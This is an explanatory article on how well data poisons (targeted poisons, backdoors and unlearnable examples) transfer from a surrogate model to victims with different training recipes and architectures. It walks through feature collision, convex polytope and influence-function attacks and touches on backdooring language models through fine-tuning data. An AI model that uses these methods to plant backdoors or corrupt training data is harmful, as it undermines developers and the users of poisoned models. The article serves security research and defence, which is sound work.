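# Transferability of Data Poisons Across Training Methods and Model Architectures

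## What does it mean for a data poison to transfer?

Data poisoning means manipulating a machine-learning model's training data to change how the finished model behaves. The examples the attacker adds or alters are the poison. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known attack was in 2006 against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and language models.

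The person who makes a poison rarely trains the model that learns from it. Someone who plants altered pictures on the web can test them only on their own network, the surrogate model. Somebody else later trains the victim model, perhaps with a different design, settings and data alongside the poison. A poison transfers if it still has its intended effect on a victim that differs from the surrogate in training method, architecture or size. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) gives a similar early definition of transferability as the extent to which attacks devised against one learning algorithm work against others. A developer gains little by keeping the training recipe secret if poisons transfer well, while an attack that looks alarming in the laboratory may do nothing in practice if they transfer badly.

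### How a network learns from its data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and its architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use them. Training sets the weights using example data, which for an image classifier are pictures with labels such as "cat" or "ship". The network makes a prediction for each picture, and a loss function compares it with the correct label and returns a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. The gradient of the loss measures how quickly, and in which direction, the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. The training program uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples, usually for several passes through the data. A language model learns in much the same way, but its first task is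 to predict the next piece of a text, so the correct answers are already in the text.

The developer chooses the hyperparameters, which include the step size, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed tend to reach similar accuracy with quite different weights. A poisoned example goes through training like any other, and the attacker can influence the victim only through the steps that example causes.

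How much of the network the poisoned data can change depends on how the network is trained. In training from scratch, the weights begin at random values and the poisoned dataset shapes all of them. In fine-tuning, the developer takes a network already trained on another dataset and continues training it on a smaller one. A variant that takes less computation freezes most of the network. The frozen part, called the feature extractor, converts each picture into a list of numbers called features, and only a small classifier on top of it learns from the new data. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) treats these as three separate settings, but the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses "fine-tuning" for the frozen case. Language models add further stages. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues,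 2025) lists pretraining, fine-tuning and preference alignment, and a poison can enter at any of them.

### Three kinds of poison

A targeted poison changes the model's output on one or a few chosen inputs. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a street-sign classifier that mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit sign but reads nearly all other signs correctly.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, a vision system fails to detect any person whose shirt has a certain symbol on it. The attacker therefore has to tamper with the training data and later place the trigger in the input when the model is in use.

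Unlearnable examples are data that someone has perturbed throughout so that a model trained on them performs badly on clean data. Much of the literature calls this availability poisoning. The "attacker" may well be the data's owner. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who adds faint noise to a selfie before posting it. The photo still works as a profile picture, but a company that scrapes it should gain nothing useful from training on it.

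Many attacks also obey a clean-label restriction, which means the attacker can alter an example but does not control its label. NIST gives the case of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools label it as malicious or benign. Without this restriction, a targeted attack on a classifier is almost trivial, since the attacker can insert a few examples with the wrong label. For images, researchers usually also limit how much each pixel value can change, often to 8 on a scale of 255, so that a poisoned picture of a cat still looks like a cat. Some attacks called "clean-label" changed images too much to serve the purpose of the restriction. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a picture of a cat that one such method altered beyond recognition.

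### Poisoning as a two-level problem

All three kinds fit one mathematical form. In notation close to that of He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, the attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; Q(\theta^*; D_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p).$$

Here $D_p$ is the poison, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of poisons the attacker may use, given limits on their number and on how visible the changes are. $D_c$ is the clean remainder of the training data, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $L$ is the training loss. The right-hand part describes the developer, who doesn't know about the attack and chooses the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise $L$. $D_T$ is the set of inputs the attacker cares about, and $Q$ is the attacker's objective, a number that is small when the attack has worked. The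 attacker controls only $D_p$ and must choose it so that the weights the developer ends up with make $Q$ small.

For a targeted poison, $Q$ is the loss on the chosen input with the attacker's desired label, such as the stop sign labelled "speed limit". For a backdoor, $D_T$ holds inputs that contain the trigger, and the attacker adds a second term to keep accuracy high on ordinary inputs. For unlearnable examples, the most direct choice of $Q$ is the negative of the loss on clean data. Huang and colleagues instead optimised both the noise and the weights to minimise the training loss, which leaves the network little to learn from the underlying image.

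Solving the problem exactly would take a full training run for every candidate poison. Good solutions exist for linear models. For deep networks, Cinà and colleagues point out that the standard gradient approach requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, and the computation needed grows with the cube of the number of weights. Attackers therefore approximate, either by simulating a few training steps on a surrogate or by assuming that the feature extractor will stay fixed. Every such approximation assumes something about how the victim will train.

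The $\arg\min$ in the formula is also ambiguous, because a deep network has many weight settings with low training loss, and the whole training recipe determines which one the developer reaches. He et al. make this explicit by considering the set of all models whose loss on the poisoned data falls below some threshold, regardless of initialisation, algorithm or architecture. A poison that works on one model in this set may have no effect on another. We can write $\theta^* = A(D_c \cup D_p, s)$, where $A$ is the complete training procedure, including the architecture, and $s$ is the seed. The poison transfers if $Q$ stays small after someone else replaces $A$ and $s$.

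### The mismatches a poison may meet

The smallest change from surrogate to victim is a new random seed, and even this has a measurable effect. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) simulated an attacker with full knowledge of an image classifier and tested the attack on 100 target images. The surrogate and victim differed only because the software did not always process the examples in the same order. The poison worked for 78 targets on the surrogate and 74 on the victim, but for only 70 on both, so the order of the data alone changed the outcome for 12 of the 100 targets. The experiment fed the poison to a network that had already learned its task. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so runs can diverge more.

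The next change is to the hyperparameters. A developer might use a different step size or number of passes, stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small), or the random flips and crops common in image training. The network's architecture stays the same, but its weights change differently during training.

A new learning algorithm changes the objective the developer minimises or the method of minimising it. The standard example is adversarial training, which trains the network on versions of each input altered to make the loss as high as possible. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training undoes the effect of Huang and colleagues' noise.

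A victim whose architecture differs from the surrogate's learns different internal features, so two images that are close together in one network's feature space may be far apart in the other's. Suciu and colleagues tested surrogates that were shallower or narrower than the victim, an image classifier. The poison worked for 65% of targets with the shallower surrogate and 67% with the narrower one, compared with 70% when the attacker had full knowledge of the victim. With 100 targets, chance alone could explain differences of that size. Both surrogates were also similar to the victim, so the result is little evidence of how well poisons transfer between very different architectures.

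A difference in model size is the hardest mismatch for an attacker to test in advance, since few people can afford a surrogate as large as a commercial language model. It is also the hardest to study in isolation, because larger models usually train on more data and with different hyperparameters, which introduces several of the other mismatches.

This ordering follows how much of the recipe changes, but a larger change does not always weaken the poison more. Huang and colleagues' noise, which was made on one network, worked on several other architectures but fails against adversarial training.

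### What the attacker knows and controls

Security researchers often classify attacks only by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, and a black-box attacker knows almost nothing beyond its outputs. Most realistic cases lie in between. To describe them, Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL model, which has four dimensions: the input features the attacker knows the victim uses (Features), the attacker's knowledge of the learning method, hyperparameters and architecture (Algorithm), the training examples the attacker has access to (Instances), and the part of the input the attacker can modify, which may be smaller than the part they can see (Leverage).

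They tested the model on a detector of malicious Android apps, a linear classifier with 545,333 yes-or-no features. In each of 1,717 simulated attacks, the attacker tried to make one malicious app pass as harmless. The attacker launched only attacks that had already worked on the surrogate.

| What the attacker lacks | Success on the surrogate | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
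| Features: knows 20% of them | 79% | 3% |
| Features: knows 60% of them | 77% | 12% |
| Algorithm: trains the surrogate with another method | 42% | 33% |
| Algorithm: does not know the hyperparameters | 38% | 35% |
| Instances: has a tenth of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| Leverage: can modify about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Missing features weakened the attack most, and the attacker would not have noticed, because the attack appeared more successful on the surrogate than it did with full knowledge. Success on a surrogate does not reliably predict success on the victim when the surrogate is a simplified version of the victim model. Limited leverage weakened the attack equally on the surrogate and the victim, so it reduces a poison's power without making it transfer any worse.

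The mismatches described above belong mostly to the Algorithm dimension, but the other dimensions overlap with it. A neural network learns its own features, so an attacker who does not know the architecture does not know the features either. Suciu and colleagues also found that their poisons depended heavily on the other examples in the training set, which an attacker on the open web seldom knows.

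### Optimised and content-based poisons

Some poisons are solutions to the two-level problem for a particular surrogate, and they can depend heavily on that surrogate. In feature collision, a common method for targeted attacks, the attacker adjusts a harmless-looking picture $x_p$ until the distance $\|\phi(x_p) - \phi(x_t)\|$ is small, where $x_t$ is the target picture and $\phi$ is the surrogate's feature extractor. A classifier that learns the label of $x_p$ will then tend to give $x_t$ the same label. The two pictures look nothing alike to a person and are close only in the feature space of $\phi$. If the victim has a different extractor, or updates its extractor during training, the pictures may no longer be close and the attack may fail. Whether the attack still works depends partly on gradient alignment, which is how closely the direction that raises the attacker's objective on the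 surrogate matches the direction that raises it on the victim.

Other poisons directly state or demonstrate the unwanted behaviour. *PoisonForge* (2026) studies language models trained on pairs of instructions and responses. The attacker adds a small number of pairs in which the response to a certain kind of task contains the attacker's chosen content. There is no trigger, and the attacker does not control the model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same kind of content injection, using training examples that mention the content. Mislabelled pictures are the equivalent for image classifiers.

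A content-based poison is made without a surrogate model, so its effect doesn't depend on how closely the victim resembles one. It works because training makes every victim imitate its data, so it should transfer between architectures far more easily than an optimised poison. It can still fail, for instance if there are too few examples to affect the model or if later training overwrites their effect. It is also easier to detect, because a person or a filter reading the data can see what it teaches. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar trade-off among backdoors, where predefined triggers take little effort to make but can be less effective and easier to detect than optimised ones.

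The distinction between the two is not sharp. Unlearnable noise usually comes from optimisation on a surrogate, but Huang and colleagues found that plain random noise also stopped a network from learning if every picture in a class carried the same pattern. Any network can learn a pattern that goes with a label. However, a developer could get round the random version by ending training early.

### Measuring success

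Targeted poisons are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of trials in which the victim model gives the answer the attacker chose. Each trial covers only one target and one training run, so a credible estimate requires many trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues average over 100, each with a randomly chosen target and one of ten pretrained copies of the network. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials under its original test conditions, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. With 100 trials, the standard error rises to 5 points when the success rate is near 50%, so small differences between victims may be due to chance.

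*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) sets out two requirements for a backdoor: a high success rate when the trigger is present, and normal behaviour and capabilities when it is absent. Tests of transfer need to measure both, because a poison that badly damages the victim model may produce the unwanted output without having installed a backdoor. Targeted poisons need the same check. Suciu and colleagues divide the poisoned model's overall performance by that of a clean model, and a ratio near 1 means little collateral damage.

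For unlearnable examples, by contrast, success means low accuracy on clean test images. Huang and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They report that the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common image network, fell from 94.77% to 19.93% when every training picture carried its own noise. Random guessing would give 10%. If another victim trained on the same poisoned data reaches 90%, the poison has failed to transfer to it.

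The amount of poison also has to be comparable between the settings being compared. Papers commonly give the poison rate, the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success at a fixed rate still depends strongly on the size of the dataset. The same poison count, or number of poisoned examples, can also correspond to different rates. For example, 500 poisoned pictures are 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images but 0.1% of a set ten times as large. A claim that a poison transfers to a bigger model trained on more data therefore needs to include both the rate and the count.

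## Why would a poison made for one model work on another?

An attacker who optimises a poison on a surrogate relies on the victim model responding to it in roughly the same way. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) worked out when this should happen. Their account covers poisoning as well as test-time attacks, which alter an input to a trained model without interfering with its training. They start with test-time attacks, which are simpler because the model's weights are fixed.

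### The gain from a borrowed gradient

Let $\ell(x)$ be the victim's loss on an input $x$ with its correct label. The attacker wants to raise this loss by adding a change $\delta$ whose length is at most $\varepsilon$. If the change is small, a straight line approximates the loss well:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, so it measures how the loss changes with each pixel and not with each weight. The attacker doesn't know $g$, but can compute the corresponding gradient $\hat g$ on the surrogate. The change that raises the surrogate's loss most is a full-length step along that gradient, $\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|$. Putting this step into the victim's approximation gives

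$$\text{gain} = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The gain is the step size times the component of the victim's gradient that lies along the surrogate's. An attacker with full knowledge would step along $g$ itself and gain $\varepsilon\|g\|$. The ratio of the two gains is $\cos\varphi$, the gradient alignment.

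Suppose an input has only two pixels, the surrogate's gradient is $(3,4)$ and the step size is 0.1. This gradient has length 5, so the attacker changes the pixels by $(0.06, 0.08)$. If the victim's gradient is $(4,3)$, its loss rises by $0.06\times4 + 0.08\times3 = 0.48$. The largest possible increase is $0.1\times5 = 0.50$, so using the surrogate's gradient achieves 96% of it. If the victim's gradient is $(4,-3)$, the two terms cancel and the loss doesn't change, although this victim is just as sensitive as the first. If the victim's gradient is $(-4,-3)$, the attack lowers its loss by 0.48.

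For real images, chance alone would produce a cosine near zero. Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.036 for an image with 784 pixels. An attack therefore transfers well only if the two models have learned something in common.

The cosine result is exact only when the limit is on the total length of the change. Poisoned images usually have a limit on each pixel instead, and the best step then moves every pixel by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the surrogate above gives the step $(0.1, 0.1)$. The victim with gradient $(4,3)$ loses 0.7, as much as it would to a full-knowledge attack, because all the signs agree. The victim with gradient $(4,-3)$ loses 0.1 out of a possible 0.7. Agreement between the models still determines how well the attack transfers,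 but the sizes of the surrogate's gradient components no longer matter.

### From an altered input to a poisoned training set

A poison affects the loss only through the weights the developer reaches by training on it. Let $x_p$ be the training example the attacker alters. Demontis and colleagues studied poisons that raise a classifier's error on clean data in general, where the attacker tries to maximise $L_{\text{val}}$, the loss on a set of clean validation examples. The derivation above still applies if $g$ and $\hat g$ become the gradients of $L_{\text{val}}$ with respect to the pixels of $x_p$. Both models take the same pixels as input, so the cosine between $g$ and $\hat g$ is defined even if the models' weights are unrelated.

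The hard part is computing how the trained weights respond to $x_p$. The standard method is implicit differentiation. If training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the training loss $L$, the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights is zero there:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, x_p) = 0.$$

This must remain true after the attacker moves $x_p$ slightly and the developer retrains. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_p$ gives

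$$\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L + \left(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} H = 0,$$

where $H = \nabla^2_\theta L$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the weights and applying the chain rule gives the poisoning gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_p} L_{\text{val}} = -\,(\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L)\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}.$$

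The last factor gives the weight changes that would do the most damage. The first gives the push that each pixel of the poison exerts on the weights. The inverse Hessian between them converts that push into a change in the weights. The change is large in directions where the training loss is flat and small where it curves sharply, because moving the weights far in those directions would raise the loss on the other training examples.

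A model with one weight, $\theta$, provides a simple check of the formula. Suppose training minimises the average of $\tfrac12(\theta - x_i)^2$ over $n$ data points, so that the trained weight $\theta^*$ is their mean. The Hessian is 1 and the mixed derivative is $-1/n$, so the formula predicts that $\theta^*$ moves by $1/n$ for each unit that one data point moves. This is correct, since moving one of $n$ numbers by one unit moves their mean by $1/n$.

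### Influence functions

The same calculation answers a more general question, namely how much any one training example matters to any one prediction. Statisticians developed the answer, the influence function, for linear models in the 1970s and 1980s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to neural networks. They give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\alpha$ in the training loss and ask how the optimum moves:

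$$\left.\frac{d\theta^*}{d\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The influence of $z$ on the loss at a test example $z_t$ follows from the chain rule:

$$I(z, z_t) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ corresponds to $\alpha = -1/n$, and adding a second copy to $\alpha = 1/n$. An example with negative influence lowers the loss at $z_t$. A targeted attacker can therefore give $z_t$ the label they want the model to output and look for training examples with strongly negative influence. If the attacker alters an existing example instead, the mixed derivative $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$ replaces $\nabla_\theta L(z)$, and the result is the poisoning gradient above, apart from a constant. Koh and Liang note that researchers had been using mathematically equivalent gradients to attack simpler classifiers since 2012.

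They tested the formula as an attack on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, trained on 900 images of each. The network was Inception v3, a large image classifier, with every layer frozen except the last. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they tried to change the prediction by altering training images so slightly that the images looked unchanged. Altering one training image was enough for 57% of the test images, altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

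This was close to an ideal case for the formula. The attacker used the victim model itself as the surrogate, and training only the last layer amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, which has a single optimum. In pixel space, the altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in Inception's feature space they moved by about that average distance. Like feature collision, such a poison depends on one particular feature extractor.

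Another of Koh and Liang's experiments bears more directly on transfer, although they didn't design it to test that. They trained a support vector machine (SVM) on the same dog and fish images, using a version that compares images by pixel distance. They then picked a test image of a fish that both the SVM and Inception classified correctly. For the SVM, training images far away in pixel space had almost no influence, while nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly hurt. For Inception, influence had much less to do with pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. So two models can make the same prediction while depending on different training examples. An attacker's model that matches the victim's accuracy, or even its individual predictions, may therefore not match the gradients the poison depends on.

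### Vulnerability, complexity and alignment

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors in their analysis. The first is the victim's vulnerability, measured by the length of its gradient, $\|g\|$. This length limits what any attack can achieve, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. If the victim's gradient in the example were $(40,30)$ instead of $(4,3)$, the alignment would be unchanged but the gain would be 4.8.

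More complex models, meaning those freer to fit their training data closely, tend to have longer gradients. Developers can reduce complexity with stronger regularisation. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient lengths are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so an SVM with longer gradients than a neural network isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

The surrogate's complexity matters because it affects how reliably the attacker can find a useful direction for the attack. If the same kind of surrogate is trained on different samples from the same source and the loss that the attack maximizes changes greatly between them, the peaks of that loss depend partly on the sample. An attack that reaches one of those peaks may fail on other models. Demontis and colleagues measure this by the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point across different training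 sets. Unlike gradient length and alignment, this variance doesn't appear in the formula for the gain.

The third factor is the alignment between the two gradients. An attacker can't measure it without access to the victim, so they have to guess which surrogate will be well aligned. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) still uses these factors to explain transfer to neural-network radio receivers.

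### Poisoning digits and faces

The poisoning experiments used two small classification tasks. In one, models learned to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s using 500 clean training examples. In the other, they learned to distinguish photographs of one famous person from those of five others, using 300 training examples. The attacker added poisoned points, up to 20% of the resulting training set (125 points for the digits). All results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

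The surrogates were four types of classifier: linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear models that minimise squared error) and SVMs with an RBF kernel (which can draw curved boundaries). Each type had a weakly regularised, more complex version and a strongly regularised, simpler one, making eight surrogates in total. The victims were the same eight kinds of model plus random forests (which combine many decision trees), two small fully connected networks and a convolutional network. The surrogates did not include neural networks, because computing the poisoning gradient for one was still an open problem in 2019.

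Stronger regularisation greatly reduced vulnerability. When the attacker had full knowledge and poisoned 5% of the digits, error rose from 4% to 30% for the weakly regularised linear SVM, but only to 6% for the strongly regularised one.

The next table gives the victims' test error (%) on the digits when poison generated on each surrogate made up 20% of the training set. "Weak" and "strong" refer to regularisation.

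| Surrogate | Logistic, weak | Logistic, strong | RBF SVM, weak | RBF SVM, strong | Random forest | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Logistic, weak | 32 | 8 | 13 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Logistic, strong | 37 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| RBF SVM, weak | 29 | 6 | 42 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| RBF SVM, strong | 14 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 5 | 9 |

Demontis and colleagues conclude that the best surrogate for poisoning usually has about the same complexity as the victim. The RBF SVM results fit this well: poison made on a weakly regularised surrogate raised a weakly regularised victim's error to 42% but barely affected a strongly regularised one. But they acknowledge that strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates worked better than matched ones on several weakly regularised linear victims.

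The inverse Hessian is a likely reason why matching helps. A regularisation penalty adds roughly the same curvature in every direction. Suppose the training loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and a poison pushes equally on both. If the penalty adds 0.01, the weights move about 50 times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one. If it adds 10, they move only 1.1 times as far. An attacker who designs a poison on the model with the small penalty will exploit a direction that is flat in that model but almost as steep as the other direction in the model with the large penalty.

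The matching rule doesn't hold for test-time attacks, which generally transferred better from the simpler surrogate, whatever the victim. In one test on the digits, attacks made on a strongly regularised linear SVM produced an average error of 69% across twelve victims, compared with 22% for attacks made on a weakly regularised one. Poisons made on the same two types of surrogate ranked the other way, with average errors of 6% for the strongly regularised type and 11% for the weakly regularised type. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker's objective, which in poisoning varies little from one training sample to another for most classifiers, so a smoother surrogate helps less and alignment matters more.

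Demontis and colleagues' measurements give only moderate support to the idea that alignment determines how well a poison transfers. For test-time attacks on the digits, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio between the victim's error under transfer and its error under a full-knowledge attack. For poisoning, the correlation was 0.31 on both the digits and the faces. Both results are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.31 means that alignment accounts for about a tenth of the variation between pairs of models. Some of the ratios were also greater than one, which is impossible if the linear account is exact, since a cosine can't exceed one. For example, the strongly regularised linear SVM had an error of 9% when the attacker had full knowledge of it, but 26% when the poison came from a strongly regularised logistic surrogate. Demontis and colleagues attribute such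 cases to the search for the poison, which can get stuck at a poor local optimum on one model and find a better one on a smoother surrogate.

Poisons transferred weakly to neural networks on the digits. With a fifth of the training data poisoned, no surrogate raised any network's error above 12%, from a clean level of 4%. The random forests' error never exceeded 6%. On the faces, error rose from 16–17% to as much as 34% for the fully connected networks, and from 26% to at most 37% for the convolutional network. Cinà and colleagues write that surrogate-based attacks transfer with high probability under mild conditions, but these results are much more uneven. They also concern poisons meant to reduce a classifier's overall accuracy. Demontis and colleagues expect targeted poisons, which have a more modest goal, to transfer more easily.

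### Where the assumptions fail for deep networks

The account depends on assumptions that hold for logistic regression and fail to various degrees for deep networks. The first is that the poison's effect is approximately linear. Demontis and colleagues note that this can hold even for larger changes if the loss has little curvature, as in strongly regularised models. But an attack usually takes many steps and recomputes the surrogate's gradient after each one. The alignment between two models' gradients at the starting point describes only the first step, and the gradients may no longer align by the end.

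The approximation becomes even less reliable when many poisons are added at once. A first-order estimate for a group of examples adds up their influences and ignores how they interact. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the training data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) adds that an estimate can rank groups of examples well and still be far off on the size of their effects. An attacker may be able to choose good poisons from the ranking alone, but would need the size of the effects to predict whether those poisons will work. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) even reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, the opposite of what adding up influences would suggest.

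Implicit differentiation also requires a well-defined optimum. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) states the classical condition as a strictly convex loss, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) requires only that the Hessian be invertible at the trained weights, but even this can fail in deep networks, where the training loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. Researchers usually address this by adding a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The calculation then works, but it describes a model that is penalized for moving away from its current weights.

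*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that the many optima of a deep network are another conceptual problem for the classical formula. The derivative describes how one optimum shifts when the data change slightly, so an attacker can't use it to predict how the poison will act at a different optimum that the victim reaches from another seed.

In practice, developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The gradient with respect to the weights is then nonzero, so the derivation's first equation is false.

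Bae and colleagues measured how much these failures matter by deleting one random training example at a time, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change in test loss with the influence function's prediction. The match was close for logistic regression. For five neural networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when they retrained from scratch, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when they continued from the already trained weights. Most of the discrepancy came from the choice of starting weights, the damping and unfinished training. Linearisation contributed much less when only one example was removed.

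Koh and Liang had obtained a correlation of 0.86 with a convolutional network, but under easier conditions. Their network had only 2,616 weights, they tested the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence, and they continued training from the existing weights. A random example has a tiny effect that the noise of retraining can easily hide, but poisons are chosen to have large effects, so Bae and colleagues' figures may be too low for poisons.

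Bae and colleagues also adjusted the finished network to the removal of one example, while penalising any change in its other predictions and any large movement of its weights. The same influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the effects of this adjustment. Influence functions are thus fairly accurate at predicting the effect of a small change to an existing model. This suggests that the theory should be more useful when the surrogate and the victim start from the same pretrained weights and training changes them little. It is much less useful to an attacker when the victim starts from random weights.

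Attackers can avoid some of these assumptions by computing the gradient differently. Gradient matching, a method for targeted poisons, avoids the inverse Hessian by looking for poisons whose training gradient points in the direction that serves the attacker. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a method that differentiates through the whole training run, after changing the training procedure so that its result varies smoothly with the data. With 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, this method lowered a network's test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. The poisoning gradient for neural networks, which could not be computed in 2019, therefore now can be. But it is still the gradient of one particular training procedure, so the poison transfers to a victim trained differently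 only if the victim shares enough of that gradient.

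## Can a targeted poison made on one image network fool a different one?

A targeted poison made on one image network can fool a different one, but how often depends heavily on the pair of networks. In tests from 2020, poisons fooled a network of another design in 7% to 87% of trials. Some of that spread comes from how researchers set up their tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues observed that the reported success of poisoning attacks often depends on the particular architecture and training protocol chosen.

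The attacks behind these figures appeared between 2018 and 2020. All are clean-label targeted attacks, in which the attacker alters training pictures of one class so that the trained network assigns that class to a target picture from another. The methods differ in what the attacker optimises on the surrogate network, and therefore in how similar the victim network must be to it.

### Surrounding the target in feature space

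Feature collision, which *Poison Frogs* introduced in 2018, starts from an ordinary picture $x_b$ of the class the attacker wants the target to end up in. The attacker solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|x - x_b\|^2 + \mu\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\|^2.$$

The first term keeps the poison $x_p$ looking like $x_b$, so that a person will still label it correctly. The second term, the collision, pulls the poison towards the target $x_t$ in the feature space of the surrogate's extractor $\phi$. The parameter $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms.

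Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, point out that a collision has to match hundreds or thousands of feature values at once, which makes it hard to reproduce in another network. They tried requiring a collision in several surrogate networks together, but each added network brought more constraints, which the optimiser often met by adding visible traces of the target to the poison images. When the target was a fish and the poisons were pictures of hooks, a fish's tail became visible in one poison and almost a whole fish in another.

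Their own method, the convex polytope attack, asks for less. It uses several poisons and requires only that the target lie somewhere between them. With $m$ surrogates and $k$ poisons $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x_j,\,c_{ij}} \; \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\,\phi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2}, \qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_{ij}=1,$$

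with a limit on how far each pixel may move. The inner sum is a weighted average of the poisons' features. The weights $c_{ij}$ can differ from one surrogate to the next, so the target may sit in a different part of the surrounded region in each.

This works because a linear classifier gives each class a convex region, which contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points. Suppose there are two features, with poisons at $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$ and the target halfway between them at $(1,1)$. The target is about 1.4 units from each poison, while a collision would require a distance close to zero. Yet any linear classifier that labels both poisons "ship" must also label the target "ship".

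The guarantee holds only if the target also lies between the poisons in the victim's feature space, which the attacker can't check. Five poisons span at most four dimensions of a space that has hundreds, so in an unfamiliar network the target will almost never lie exactly between them. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is often enough for the target to be near the polytope the poisons form, and that the region near a polytope is larger than the region near a single point.

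They also varied the surrogates with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. The poison is therefore crafted against a slightly different network each time, which gives some of the benefit of a larger ensemble without the extra memory.

The polytope attack was tested on victims trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned on 500 others. Five of the 500 were poisoned pictures of ships, meant to make the victim classify one particular frog image as a ship. The experiment was repeated for 50 frog images. The surrogates were 18 networks from six architectures, and the victims were newly trained networks from those six and two others, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. With frozen feature extractors, the polytope attack fooled most victims close to or more than 50% of the time, while feature collision, using the same surrogates, never fooled any victim more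 than half the time. In a further test with surrogates from four architectures, the polytope attack still transferred when surrogates and victims shared no training images.

When the victim fine-tuned all its layers, the attack almost never worked. It failed completely on ResNet50, which was among the surrogate architectures, and did best on ResNet18, which was not. Zhu and colleagues think that networks that generalise better can learn to distinguish the poisons from the target's class. Surrounding the target at several depths of the network at once raised success above 60% on every victim whose architecture was among the surrogates, but GoogLeNet, whose design differed more from theirs, remained very hard to fool.

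*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) places the centre of the poisons close to the target. The original objective reaches its minimum as soon as the target touches the edge of the region the poisons surround. A small difference in the victim's features can then put the target outside that region, so a target near the centre should have more margin. The new version improved success by 26.75% when the victim fine-tuned the whole network, and ran 12 times as fast.

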